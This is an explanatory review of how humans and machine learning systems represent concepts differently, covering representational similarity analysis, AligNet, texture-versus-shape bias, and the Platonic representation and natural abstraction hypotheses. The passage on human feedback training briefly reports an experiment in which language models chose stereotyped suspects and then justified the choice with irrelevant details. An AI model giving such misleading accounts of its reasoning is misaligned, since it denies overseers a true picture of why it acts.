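# Representational differences between humans and machines and their consequences for alignment

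## What it means for people and machines to represent the world differently

People and machine learning systems often use different internal representations to sort, describe and evaluate the world. A person looking at a street sees cars, a bike lane and a cyclist about to turn. A neural network given a photograph of the same street converts it into long lists of numbers, which may not divide the scene the way the person does. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because almost every way of instructing a machine (a label, a rating, an English sentence) works only if the person and the machine connect it with the same thing.

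A farmer who wants a camera to sound an alarm when a wolf comes near the sheep might train a neural network on photographs labeled "wolf" or "no wolf". For each photograph, the network computes a list of, say, 500 numbers, the activations of its internal units, and its answer depends on them. This list is the network's *representation* of the photograph. In general, a representation is the internal form in which a person or a system encodes a situation, and it determines what the person or system can tell apart and what it treats as alike. The 500 numbers act as coordinates, so each photograph has a position in a 500-dimensional space, which researchers call the network's *latent space*.

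A *concept* is a reusable unit of a representation that helps to solve a task or state a goal. The farmer can use the concept "wolf" to set the alarm, warn a neighbour or read tracks in the mud. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Like many researchers, they look for concepts as directions in latent space, so a photograph further along the "wolf" direction would count as more wolf-like. They call the assumption that concepts are directions a strong one with a surprising amount of evidence behind it, and they accept that their search will miss any concept that a network encodes in a more complex way.

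If most of the wolves in the farmer's photographs stand on snow, the network can score well by detecting snow. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background. The farmer and such a network use the same word for different concepts, so the alarm would go off when it snowed and miss a wolf that came in July.

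### Two overlapping sets

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures everything that humans represent and everything that machines represent as two overlapping circles, H and M. Kim presented this picture in a keynote at a machine learning conference in 2022, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes. Schut and colleagues put the picture into notation the following year.

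The overlap, M∩H, contains what both represent. A well-trained farm camera and its owner might both separate four-legged animals from fence posts.

H−M contains what people represent and machines do not. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, explains this region with the example of two people from different cultures. The Korean word *jeong* names a non-romantic attachment, somewhere between liking and love, that grows only with time. A listener who does not know Korean culture needs a good deal of background to understand it. Some of what people value may be similarly hard to explain to a machine, which has no vocabulary for it yet.

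M−H contains what only machines represent. Kim's example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Players could explain it only afterwards and at length. Kim expects unwelcome surprises to come from M−H as well, since people cannot prepare for behaviour that depends on distinctions they do not make.

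Kim argues that interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside AI systems, worked for years as if M and H were equal, and offers a 2018 result as a warning. Saliency maps highlight the pixels of an image that supposedly drove a network's answer. Kim and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network, which made its answers meaningless, but the maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of the intact network. People took the maps for explanations because they were in human terms, but they carried almost no information about the machine.

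The circles simplify in two ways. First, H is not one set, because people's concepts differ. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports a study by Marti and colleagues of how people rate the similarity of common animals and politicians. The study suggests that even a simple concept has 10 to 30 variants in the population, and that people wrongly assume others share theirs. Second, the size of M−H depends on what counts as a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) counts any property whose value some function of the machine determines, down to "neuron 1383 fires". By that standard M−H is enormous, and most of it is uninteresting. It is much smaller under Schut and colleagues' definition, which requires a concept to be useful for a task.

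It is harder to say how much of M−H people could ever understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that a person could grasp with effort or a good explanation from "alien concepts", which have no effective translation into human terms. Interpretability research rests on the unproven conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to how AI systems behave.

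### Measuring agreement

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which the representations of two systems agree. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on it in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and identifies three aims: measuring the agreement, bringing two representations into a shared space, and making them agree more.

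A brain and a neural network have no parts in common, so researchers cannot compare their activity number by number. They usually compare relations between items instead. For example, two people may experience red differently, but if both find red closer to purple than to green, the difference does not hinder them in talking about colours. To compare two systems, researchers take a set of items, record how similar each system finds every pair in a *similarity matrix*, and then compare the two matrices. This method, which came from neuroscience, is called representational similarity analysis.

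Suppose each pair of photographs in a set of four gets two similarity ratings, from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (the same). The farmer gives one directly, and a researcher computes the other from the snow-detecting network's activations, for instance by correlating the lists of activations for the two photographs. The numbers here are invented.

The farmer:

| | Wolf on snow | Wolf on grass | Sheep on snow | Sheep on grass |
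|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolf on snow** | – | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| **Wolf on grass** | 9 | – | 2 | 3 |
| **Sheep on snow** | 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| **Sheep on grass** | 1 | 3 | 8 | – |

The network:

| | Wolf on snow | Wolf on grass | Sheep on snow | Sheep on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wolf on snow** | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| **Wolf on grass** | 4 | – | 2 | 8 |
| **Sheep on snow** | 9 | 2 | – | 3 |
| **Sheep on grass** | 1 | 8 | 3 | – |

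Each matrix holds six different numbers, one per pair. Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice for the comparison, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. The farmer ranks the two wolves first, the two sheep second, the two snow scenes third and the two grass scenes fourth. The network has the snow scenes first, the grass scenes second, the wolves third and the sheep fourth. Both put the same two pairs in fifth and sixth place. Four pairs therefore differ by two ranks each, and the squared differences add up to 16. With n = 6 pairs, the formula gives

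ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54,

where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

A score of 0.54 is useless for the farmer's purposes, even though it looks like fair agreement. All of it comes from the two pairs that share neither animal nor background, which anyone would call unlike. On the other four pairs alone, the correlation is −0.6. A different choice of photographs can hide the problem completely. With two wolves on snow and two sheep on grass, both parties could rate every matching pair 9 and every mixed pair 1, and the score would be a perfect 1 even though neither had changed how it judges similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a real version of this problem, in which shape and texture go together in natural photographs and can mask the fact that people and networks recognise objects by different features. They recommend testing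 on both natural and controlled images, and on categories held back from the analysis.

The choice of measure also matters, because measures that capture different kinds of similarity can disagree without either being wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that carry the same pair of signals. The first devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and the rest to signal B, and the second does the reverse. The two systems come out as identical under regression, which predicts one system's activity from the other's, but as very dissimilar under representational similarity analysis.

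A similarity score also doesn't establish whether a system uses the representation when it acts. A network might encode the animal accurately and still set off the alarm because of the snow. A feature's share of the network's activity is also a poor guide to its role. *Representation biases* (2025) shows that some features account for far more of the variation in a network's activations than others that do a similar job in the computation, which produces surprising similarity scores. In the farmer's network, snow could therefore dominate the matrix while a weak signal for the animal determined the answer.

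Researchers are still studying how well a representational similarity score predicts shared behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that two systems were almost certain to perform alike when their representational similarity was close to its maximum, but that systems often performed alike despite having very different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, a simplified kind that permits exact mathematics. It finds that scores based on similarity matrices track shared function reliably only when some constraint forces a network into one particular similarity matrix. Without the constraint, the scores varied unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones. A near-perfect score on varied items is therefore decent evidence of similar behaviour, but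 a low or middling score by itself is weak evidence either way. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also judge most current benchmarks for language models unsuited to measuring representational alignment with people.

### Knowledge, values and objectives

A camera could share the farmer's concept of a wolf and still fail the farmer, because concepts are distinct from knowledge, values and objectives. *Knowledge* is about what is true, such as whether a wolf is at the fence. *Values* are about what is good: the farmer wants the sheep alive, and perhaps the wolf unharmed and the neighbours asleep. An *objective* is what a system is trained or told to pursue, which for the camera is to reproduce the labels on a set of photographs. Fog on the lens may keep the camera from knowing that a wolf is there, or it may know about the wolf but pursue an objective that leaves out the neighbours. Finding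 the concept "wolf" inside the network does not show what the camera knows or whether its objective matches the farmer's values. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly separates the study of a system's concepts from the study of its propositional attitudes, such as believing that a wolf is near or wanting it to leave.

Researchers often write an objective or a value as a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it as R: S × A → ℝ, where S is the set of possible states of the world and A is the set of possible actions. The system looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, after multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. The camera might get 1 for an alarm with a wolf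 present and −1 for a false alarm. But something has to determine which states contain a wolf. If the description of the state only distinguishes snow from no snow, the function ends up rewarding alarms in snow, whatever its author meant. Because rewards depend on concepts in this way, the paper argues that people and machines must align their concepts before they can align their values.

*Value alignment* means that a system acts in accordance with what people value. It raises the technical question of how to build values into a machine and the normative question of which values to build in. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of the term varied, were often shallow, and were missing from some papers. Some authors use it to mean matching objective functions, while others use it for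 a broad goal without saying how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues prefer to treat value alignment as a continuing process between people and machines, because values vary with context and the machines may themselves change what people value.

### Disagreement with and without shared concepts

When a person and a machine give different answers, they may share the same concepts but judge differently, or they may use different concepts. The published version of *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2024) calls the first *divergence* and the second *misalignment*, meaning misalignment of representations. Divergence is a distance between judgements. If Galileo gave the statement "the sun is the centre of the universe" the probability P_G and Pope Urban VIII gave it P_U, their divergence was |P_G − P_U|, which was large. Yet early sun-centred and earth-centred models predicted much the same positions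 for the planets in the sky. The two men would have agreed on whether an eclipse would fall on a certain date, even though they represented the heavens differently.

The same article uses compulsory vaccination to show that people who represent an issue differently can still agree on it, and that people who seem to represent it the same way can disagree. Two people may differ over which institutions produce vaccines, but both favour a mandate because each trusts the institution they have in mind. Two others may agree that vaccines come from scientific research but split over the mandate because one of them distrusts academic science. That trust is also part of how they represent the issue, but the measurement left it out. A finding that two parties share concepts therefore applies only to the concepts that were measured.

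Parties who share concepts can try to settle a dispute by looking at more evidence, but when their concepts differ, the same evidence may confirm both sides. For example, stars look the same size all year round. This fitted both the earth-centred model, in which the earth stays at the same distance from them, and the sun-centred model, in which they are too far away for the earth's motion to show. Observations of Venus could discriminate between the models because they made different predictions about it. Rane and colleagues (2024) take another example from developmental psychology. A young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a wide glass and a narrow one, and insists that the narrow glass holds more because the juice in it is taller. The child has seen everything the adult saw but lacks the concept of volume, so the two will struggle to agree on fair shares.

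This exposes a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training AI systems in which people rate a model's outputs and training favours the kind they rate highly. Oktar and colleagues point out that the method reduces divergence but may leave the representations unchanged. It may even hide the difference, because training discourages the answers that would have revealed it. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues gave language models ambiguous stories about two suspects and swapped the suspects' race and gender between versions. The models picked the stereotyped suspect and then justified the choice with irrelevant details of the story.

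### Possible responses

One response is to change the machine so that its representations include or resemble those of people. This moves things from H−M into the overlap between the two circles. It suits cases like the farmer's, where the human concept is clearly right. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that someone has to choose which people the machine should match, and that this choice can build in a bias.

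People can also change their own understanding by learning some of what lies in M−H. Kim argues for this on grounds of safety and also benefit, since a doctor who learned the reasoning behind a machine's diagnosis could apply it elsewhere. *Agentic interpretability*, the approach of the 2025 paper quoted earlier on neuron 1383, tests whether the teaching succeeded by having the person predict the concept's value on new examples and comparing those predictions with the machine's own values. Schut and colleagues tried such teaching with the chess program AlphaZero.

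A shared language would let people and machines learn concepts from each other. Kim (2022), in the keynote abstract *Beyond interpretability*, makes such a language the ultimate goal and expects it to be imperfect but useful, like human languages. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *Position*, propose building it from new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that people need.

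The remaining option is to wait and hope that better models will represent the world more as people do. The evidence up to 2023 was mixed. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that different networks tend to develop similar representations, but also that object recognition models with higher accuracy often matched human judgements less well.

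## Retraining image models to group things as people do

An image classifier can score well by using patterns that no person can see. The evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to people but that a classifier misclassifies. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a dog "cat" after a tiny change to its pixels. Earlier explanations attributed such errors to accidents of high-dimensional geometry or to too little training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the change adds a pattern that correlates with cats in ordinary photographs but that people do not perceive.

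They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose there are two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. The invisible patterns are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, and these patterns can raise accuracy as much as an ear or a tail does.

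To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and changed its label to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person every image in the set looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the new classes at random, it got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Classifiers trained on the original data got 95.3% and 96.6%.

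In a harsher version, all images of one class were given the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled a cat. A network that learned the visible features of dogs would then classify every real dog as a cat. The new classifier still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy. This result is better evidence than the random version, where a small amount of visible information can leak through the alteration.

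Later work has narrowed the claim without overturning it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that a classifier's non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image, which suggests that these features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network and use no predictive pattern. People may also notice non-robust features more than the theory implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give an adversarial image and scored well above chance on most images.

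Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks will become robust and interpretable only if training explicitly includes "human priors", meaning human assumptions about which features should count.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had already found that when an object's shape and texture conflict, people classify it mainly by shape and networks rely more on texture. They generated 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and four networks sort them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

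Training on ImageNet does little to discourage models from relying on texture. A network that could only combine evidence from patches 33 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 86.4% of the test photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. To make texture useless as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

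*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still favour texture over shape on tests of this kind, but that adding guidance from language during training made networks rely more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) obtained shape-based networks with training that imitates how human vision develops.

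The test has flaws, however. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposedly pure textures contain outlines of objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture alone raised networks' shape scores, even though the object's shape was unchanged. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents shape better. Even a network that always recognised cats by their shape might represent them as more similar to teapots than to dogs.

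### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, set out to correct how models relate one kind of thing to another. Their method, AligNet, builds on the odd-one-out task from cognitive science, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

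Researchers compute a vision model's odd-one-out choice from its representations of three images, which are lists of numbers. For each pair of images, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products to get the pair's similarity. The image outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. A softmax function turns the three similarities into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. For example, if the similarities were 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish and 0 for cat and starfish, the probability of being the odd one out would be about 0.67 for the starfish, 0.24 for the cat and 0.09 for the fox, so the model would pick the starfish.

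The human data come from THINGS, a public collection of object images. Researchers have gathered 4.7 million odd-one-out choices on it from 12,340 people, but these cover only 1,854 images, one per type of object. That is too few to train a large model directly. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in a longer preprint with the same title, report that models trained directly on THINGS almost always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example. AligNet therefore uses a second model, the *teacher*, as an intermediate step.

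The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images paired with text. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze it and learned a single adjustment to its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the original list of 1,152 numbers for an image, and W and b are the same for all images. They chose W and b so that the probabilities computed from x′ would match the probabilities that people choose each pair. Each response records only one choice, so they first estimated the human probabilities for each triplet using a statistical model of the whole data set. A penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, which helps near neighbours stay near neighbours. The adjustment raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS triplets from 44.24% to 61.7%, compared with 66.67% agreement among people.

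The researchers then used the teacher instead of people to judge new images. They sorted about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by their adjusted representations. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for every triplet. These probabilities are *pseudo-labels*, since no person judged the triplets.

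The last step is *distillation*, in which other models, the *students*, learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For each triplet, training lowers

Σ p log(p/q),

where p stands for the teacher's three probabilities and q for the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree, and grows as they move apart. A second term holds the student's weights near their starting values. The students included ordinary classifiers, models trained on images alone, and models trained on images with text.

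### Near relatives and broad categories

Before AligNet, a standard classifier, ViT-B, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similarities in texture, colour or background. This is unsurprising given how classifiers learn. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are closely related, such as breeds of dog, so a classifier must learn fine distinctions. But its training score depends only on the probability it gives the right label. The score penalises mistaking a lizard for a leaf no more than mistaking it for another kind of lizard, and it doesn't reward the network for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to leaves.

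*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) supports this explanation. Networks trained only on very coarse labels agreed with the THINGS judgements better than any other network in the comparison, including one trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Training on coarse labels is therefore an alternative to AligNet that needs no similarity judgements.

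After retraining with AligNet, the model's representations of lizards moved away from those of fruit and towards those of other animals. To measure such changes, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new data set, Levels, in which 473 people picked the odd one out in triplets of images, with five judgements per triplet. Coarse triplets show three broadly different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a model made the same choice as the majority of people, before and after AligNet.

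| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-L** (classifier) | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| **CapPa** (captioning) | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| **SigLIP** (images and text) | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| **DINOv2** (images alone) | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
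| **Agreement among people** | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

ViT-L beat the human score on boundary triplets but was barely better than chance (33%) on coarse triplets. AligNet raised coarse accuracy across all the students from 35.45–57.38% to 65.70–68.60%. Models can tell whether two images belong to the same narrow category, but most also matched people poorly on fine triplets, which compare images within a category, and all remained below the human score after AligNet.

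The two Gemini models, general-purpose systems that Google has since replaced, answered a written version of the question. On coarse triplets, 2.5 Pro did better than any vision model that had not been retrained, but worse than every AligNet student. Training on a lot of language had therefore closed only part of the gap.

On coarse triplets, every student exceeded the 61.92% agreement among people, but this doesn't mean that the students judge similarity better than people do. To get the human figure, the researchers compared the choice of one of the five participants with the majority of the other four. They compared each model with the majority of all five. Individuals are erratic, and a majority averages much of that out. If six in ten people would pick the most popular answer on every triplet, a person would agree with that answer 60% of the time on average, but a model that always gave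 it would agree 100% of the time. AligNet trains its students on something close to average opinion, so they can match the majority more often than a typical person does.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal. They measured people's uncertainty by the time they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.014 to 0.184 for the base models and from 0.479 to 0.506 after AligNet.

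Most of the models improved at ordinary recognition tasks too. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### Whether human-like structure costs useful knowledge

Making a model more like people could discard useful parts of M−H, the knowledge that only machines have. Older results give this worry some support. When Ilyas and colleagues removed the invisible features from the training data, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on repainted photographs scored 60.18% on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for one trained on ordinary photographs. But when they trained the network on both kinds and finished with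 ordinary photographs, it reached 76.72%. The network could apparently learn about shape without losing what it had gained from texture.

AligNet resembles the mixed training, since its penalties preserve much of the original structure. Its 32 improvements out of 40 suggest there was no large loss, but there were some small ones. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects, and the effect on unusual images ranged from negligible to harmful for the newer SigLIP2. Strong models have less to gain from the method, which may limit its appeal as base models improve.

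Most of the improvement in learning from one example came from the teacher and the distillation. The preprint describes a control in which students learned from a version of the same teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices, and these students still showed most of the improvement. The adjustment added a small further gain, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons.

Structure unlike people's can also help a model learn from few examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found a U-shaped relation between a model's similarity to people and how well it does this. Models very similar to people and models very different from them both learned well, and those in between did worse.

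Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the similarity judgements of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and asked people what the images that scored highest on a dimension had in common. Raters found no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that other models rarely shared, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. Yet the rare dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the common ones did. Much of that structure is therefore opaque to people, though some of it may be noise from training. A model's performance did not explain how many widely shared dimensions it had, so having many opaque ones does not seem to be a sign of a better model. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements.

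On present evidence, the objection is strong against methods that replace a machine's features and fairly weak against methods that add human structure to them. But the recognition tests use categories that people drew up, so a model could pass every test even if retraining had erased a distinction that people do not make, such as a sign of disease that no doctor knows.

### From objects to values

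A model can learn to group a cat with a fox rather than a starfish without learning that it is wrong to hurt animals. None of the AligNet experiments tests whether a model has learned human values. The 2023 survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* warns that a closer match between representations does not always make behaviour more aligned.

This work bears on alignment indirectly. A system that groups lizards with fruit will misapply any rule about animals, however well the rule is written. Broad categories may also make a model easier to inspect. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that the models that agreed most with people on THINGS were also the easiest for people to interpret, with correlations of about 0.85. Agreement on fine visual similarity was not related to interpretability. The result is tentative because the correlation for coarse judgements from Levels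 was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

A harder problem is that AligNet gives each pair of images one fixed similarity value, while people's judgements of similarity depend on the situation. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) studied how people choose the odd one out of three images when they also see a reference image. Given a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picked the dog, since the other two are vehicles. People who had a deer as their reference picked the canoe, since the other two images contain animals. Letting the reference image change the weight of different features improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%, and the AligNet models also improved. Judgements about what is good probably depend on the situation at least as much as judgements of similarity do.

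Success with photographs may not carry over to language, in which people express many of their values. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested 12 widely used embedding models, which turn text or images into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They found that the models agreed only partly with human judgements of similarity. The models that handle both images and text agreed with people most when comparing two images and least when comparing two texts.

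Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may differ between individuals and cultures, and that human judgement has flaws that a machine need not copy. Differences between people matter more for values than for objects. AligNet treats disagreement as uncertainty about a common answer, which is reasonable when one person in five picks the fox. But if one person in five objects to a medical procedure, a model that gives the majority's answer with slightly less confidence has not represented the objection. Experiments that use similarity ratings to teach machines moral judgements have the same problem.

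## Whether the gap closes by itself as models improve

Repairs such as AligNet would be unnecessary if models came to represent the world as people do simply by getting better. Two hypotheses suggest this could happen. Both hold that the world has a structure that any good learner, human or machine, will find.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one representation, even when they differ in design, training objective and type of data. It claims that the distances between items in one network's representation increasingly match the distances in another's. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of one world, and Huh and colleagues expect networks trained on either to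 arrive at the same statistical model of it.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between networks by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item in a test set, they listed the k items that each network placed closest to it. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks agreed with each other more than weak models did. They then compared vision models given images from Wikipedia with language models given only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

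"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why the representations of different models should converge. First, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. A network that detects snow can pass for a wolf detector if only the wolves were photographed in snow, but it would fail if it also had to tell which animals were asleep. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to find the best solution, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to settle on a complicated one that other networks don't share.

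For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues derive what the shared representation would be. The world consists of separate events, and every event has exactly one photograph and one description. A *contrastive learner* practises telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b is, up to a constant,

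log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose wolves make up 1% of observations and sheep 2%. If the two were unrelated, they would make up 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of nearby pairs. If the true figure is 0.001, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is log 5 ≈ 1.6. The ratio is the same for photographs as for descriptions, so a learner that only sees and a learner that only reads end up with the same similarities. Something like this happens with colours. Huh and colleagues worked out similarities between colours from how they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models, and both roughly reproduced the way people perceive colours.

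Real photographs and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. For example, an image can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption can't fully describe a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together, which fits their account. They also concede that AI researchers often try to build systems that imitate people, so some of the convergence may come from their choices.

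### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar idea from physics. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, as he states it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), has three parts. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, for example, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. The second is that people's everyday concepts summarise this information, and the third is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. If the hypothesis is true, a machine that learns about the world will acquire concepts such as "tree" and "person" without special effort from its designers.

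It is not obvious why this should be so, since two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must nevertheless carry over from one model to another. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Take two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, and let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in each. The temperature, Λ, satisfies two conditions:

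- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out the temperature, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
- **Mediation:** for an observer who knows the temperature, the molecules in one part provide no further information about those in the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes it as summarising "all and only" the information about one part that is relevant to the other.

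Suppose a machine makes the same predictions about the gas as a physicist but explains them with a different latent, which also satisfies mediation. The machine's latent must then capture everything that the two parts have in common. This includes the temperature, because either part determines it, so the machine's latent must determine the temperature, whatever else it contains. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if a latent lacks redundancy, another observer could make the same predictions without having it. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

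The theorem applies only if both observers make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts. The farmer and the snow-detecting network do not make the same predictions. Natural latents also don't exist for every system, and nobody has shown that concepts such as "fair" or "cruel" correspond to any. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees that the machine has the information but not that people can find it. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) lists which representations are natural among the unsolved problems.

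### Evidence from brains, coarse labels and other senses

Models could converge with each other without becoming more like people. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both kinds of agreement. They took brain scans of people looking at natural photographs, showed the same photographs to vision models, and tried to predict the scans from the models' representations. They also predicted each model's representations from those of other models. They reduced every representation to 300 numbers per image to keep large models from having an advantage, and tested all predictions on new images.

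Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately had representations more similar to each other's and to the brain's. In some higher visual areas, the median model reached about 60% of the best score that noise in the scans allows. Most of the analysis concerned one family of networks, but the relationships held, somewhat more weakly, across 51 models from four families. Representations were still much more similar within a family than between families, so a network's design continues to shape them.

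Yu and colleagues also found that models that agreed more with each other and with the brain had lower *local intrinsic dimension*, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a model's representations of similar images vary. Local intrinsic dimension also fell as models grew (its correlation with the logarithm of model size was −0.756). It remains unclear why this property matters.

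Making models larger may not be the best way to get human-like representations. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner split the ImageNet photographs in half along each of the three directions in which an existing network's representations varied most, which gave eight classes. Networks trained from scratch on these classes agreed with brain recordings from eight people and two macaques at least as well as networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 classes. They also agreed with human similarity judgements better than some large, widely used models, including CLIP and DINOv3.

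How well the networks matched the brain depended on which eight classes they were trained on. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixels, which separate images by features such as brightness, the trained networks matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. The successful classes carried over some of what the existing network had learned, although categories that people defined by hand produced similar results.

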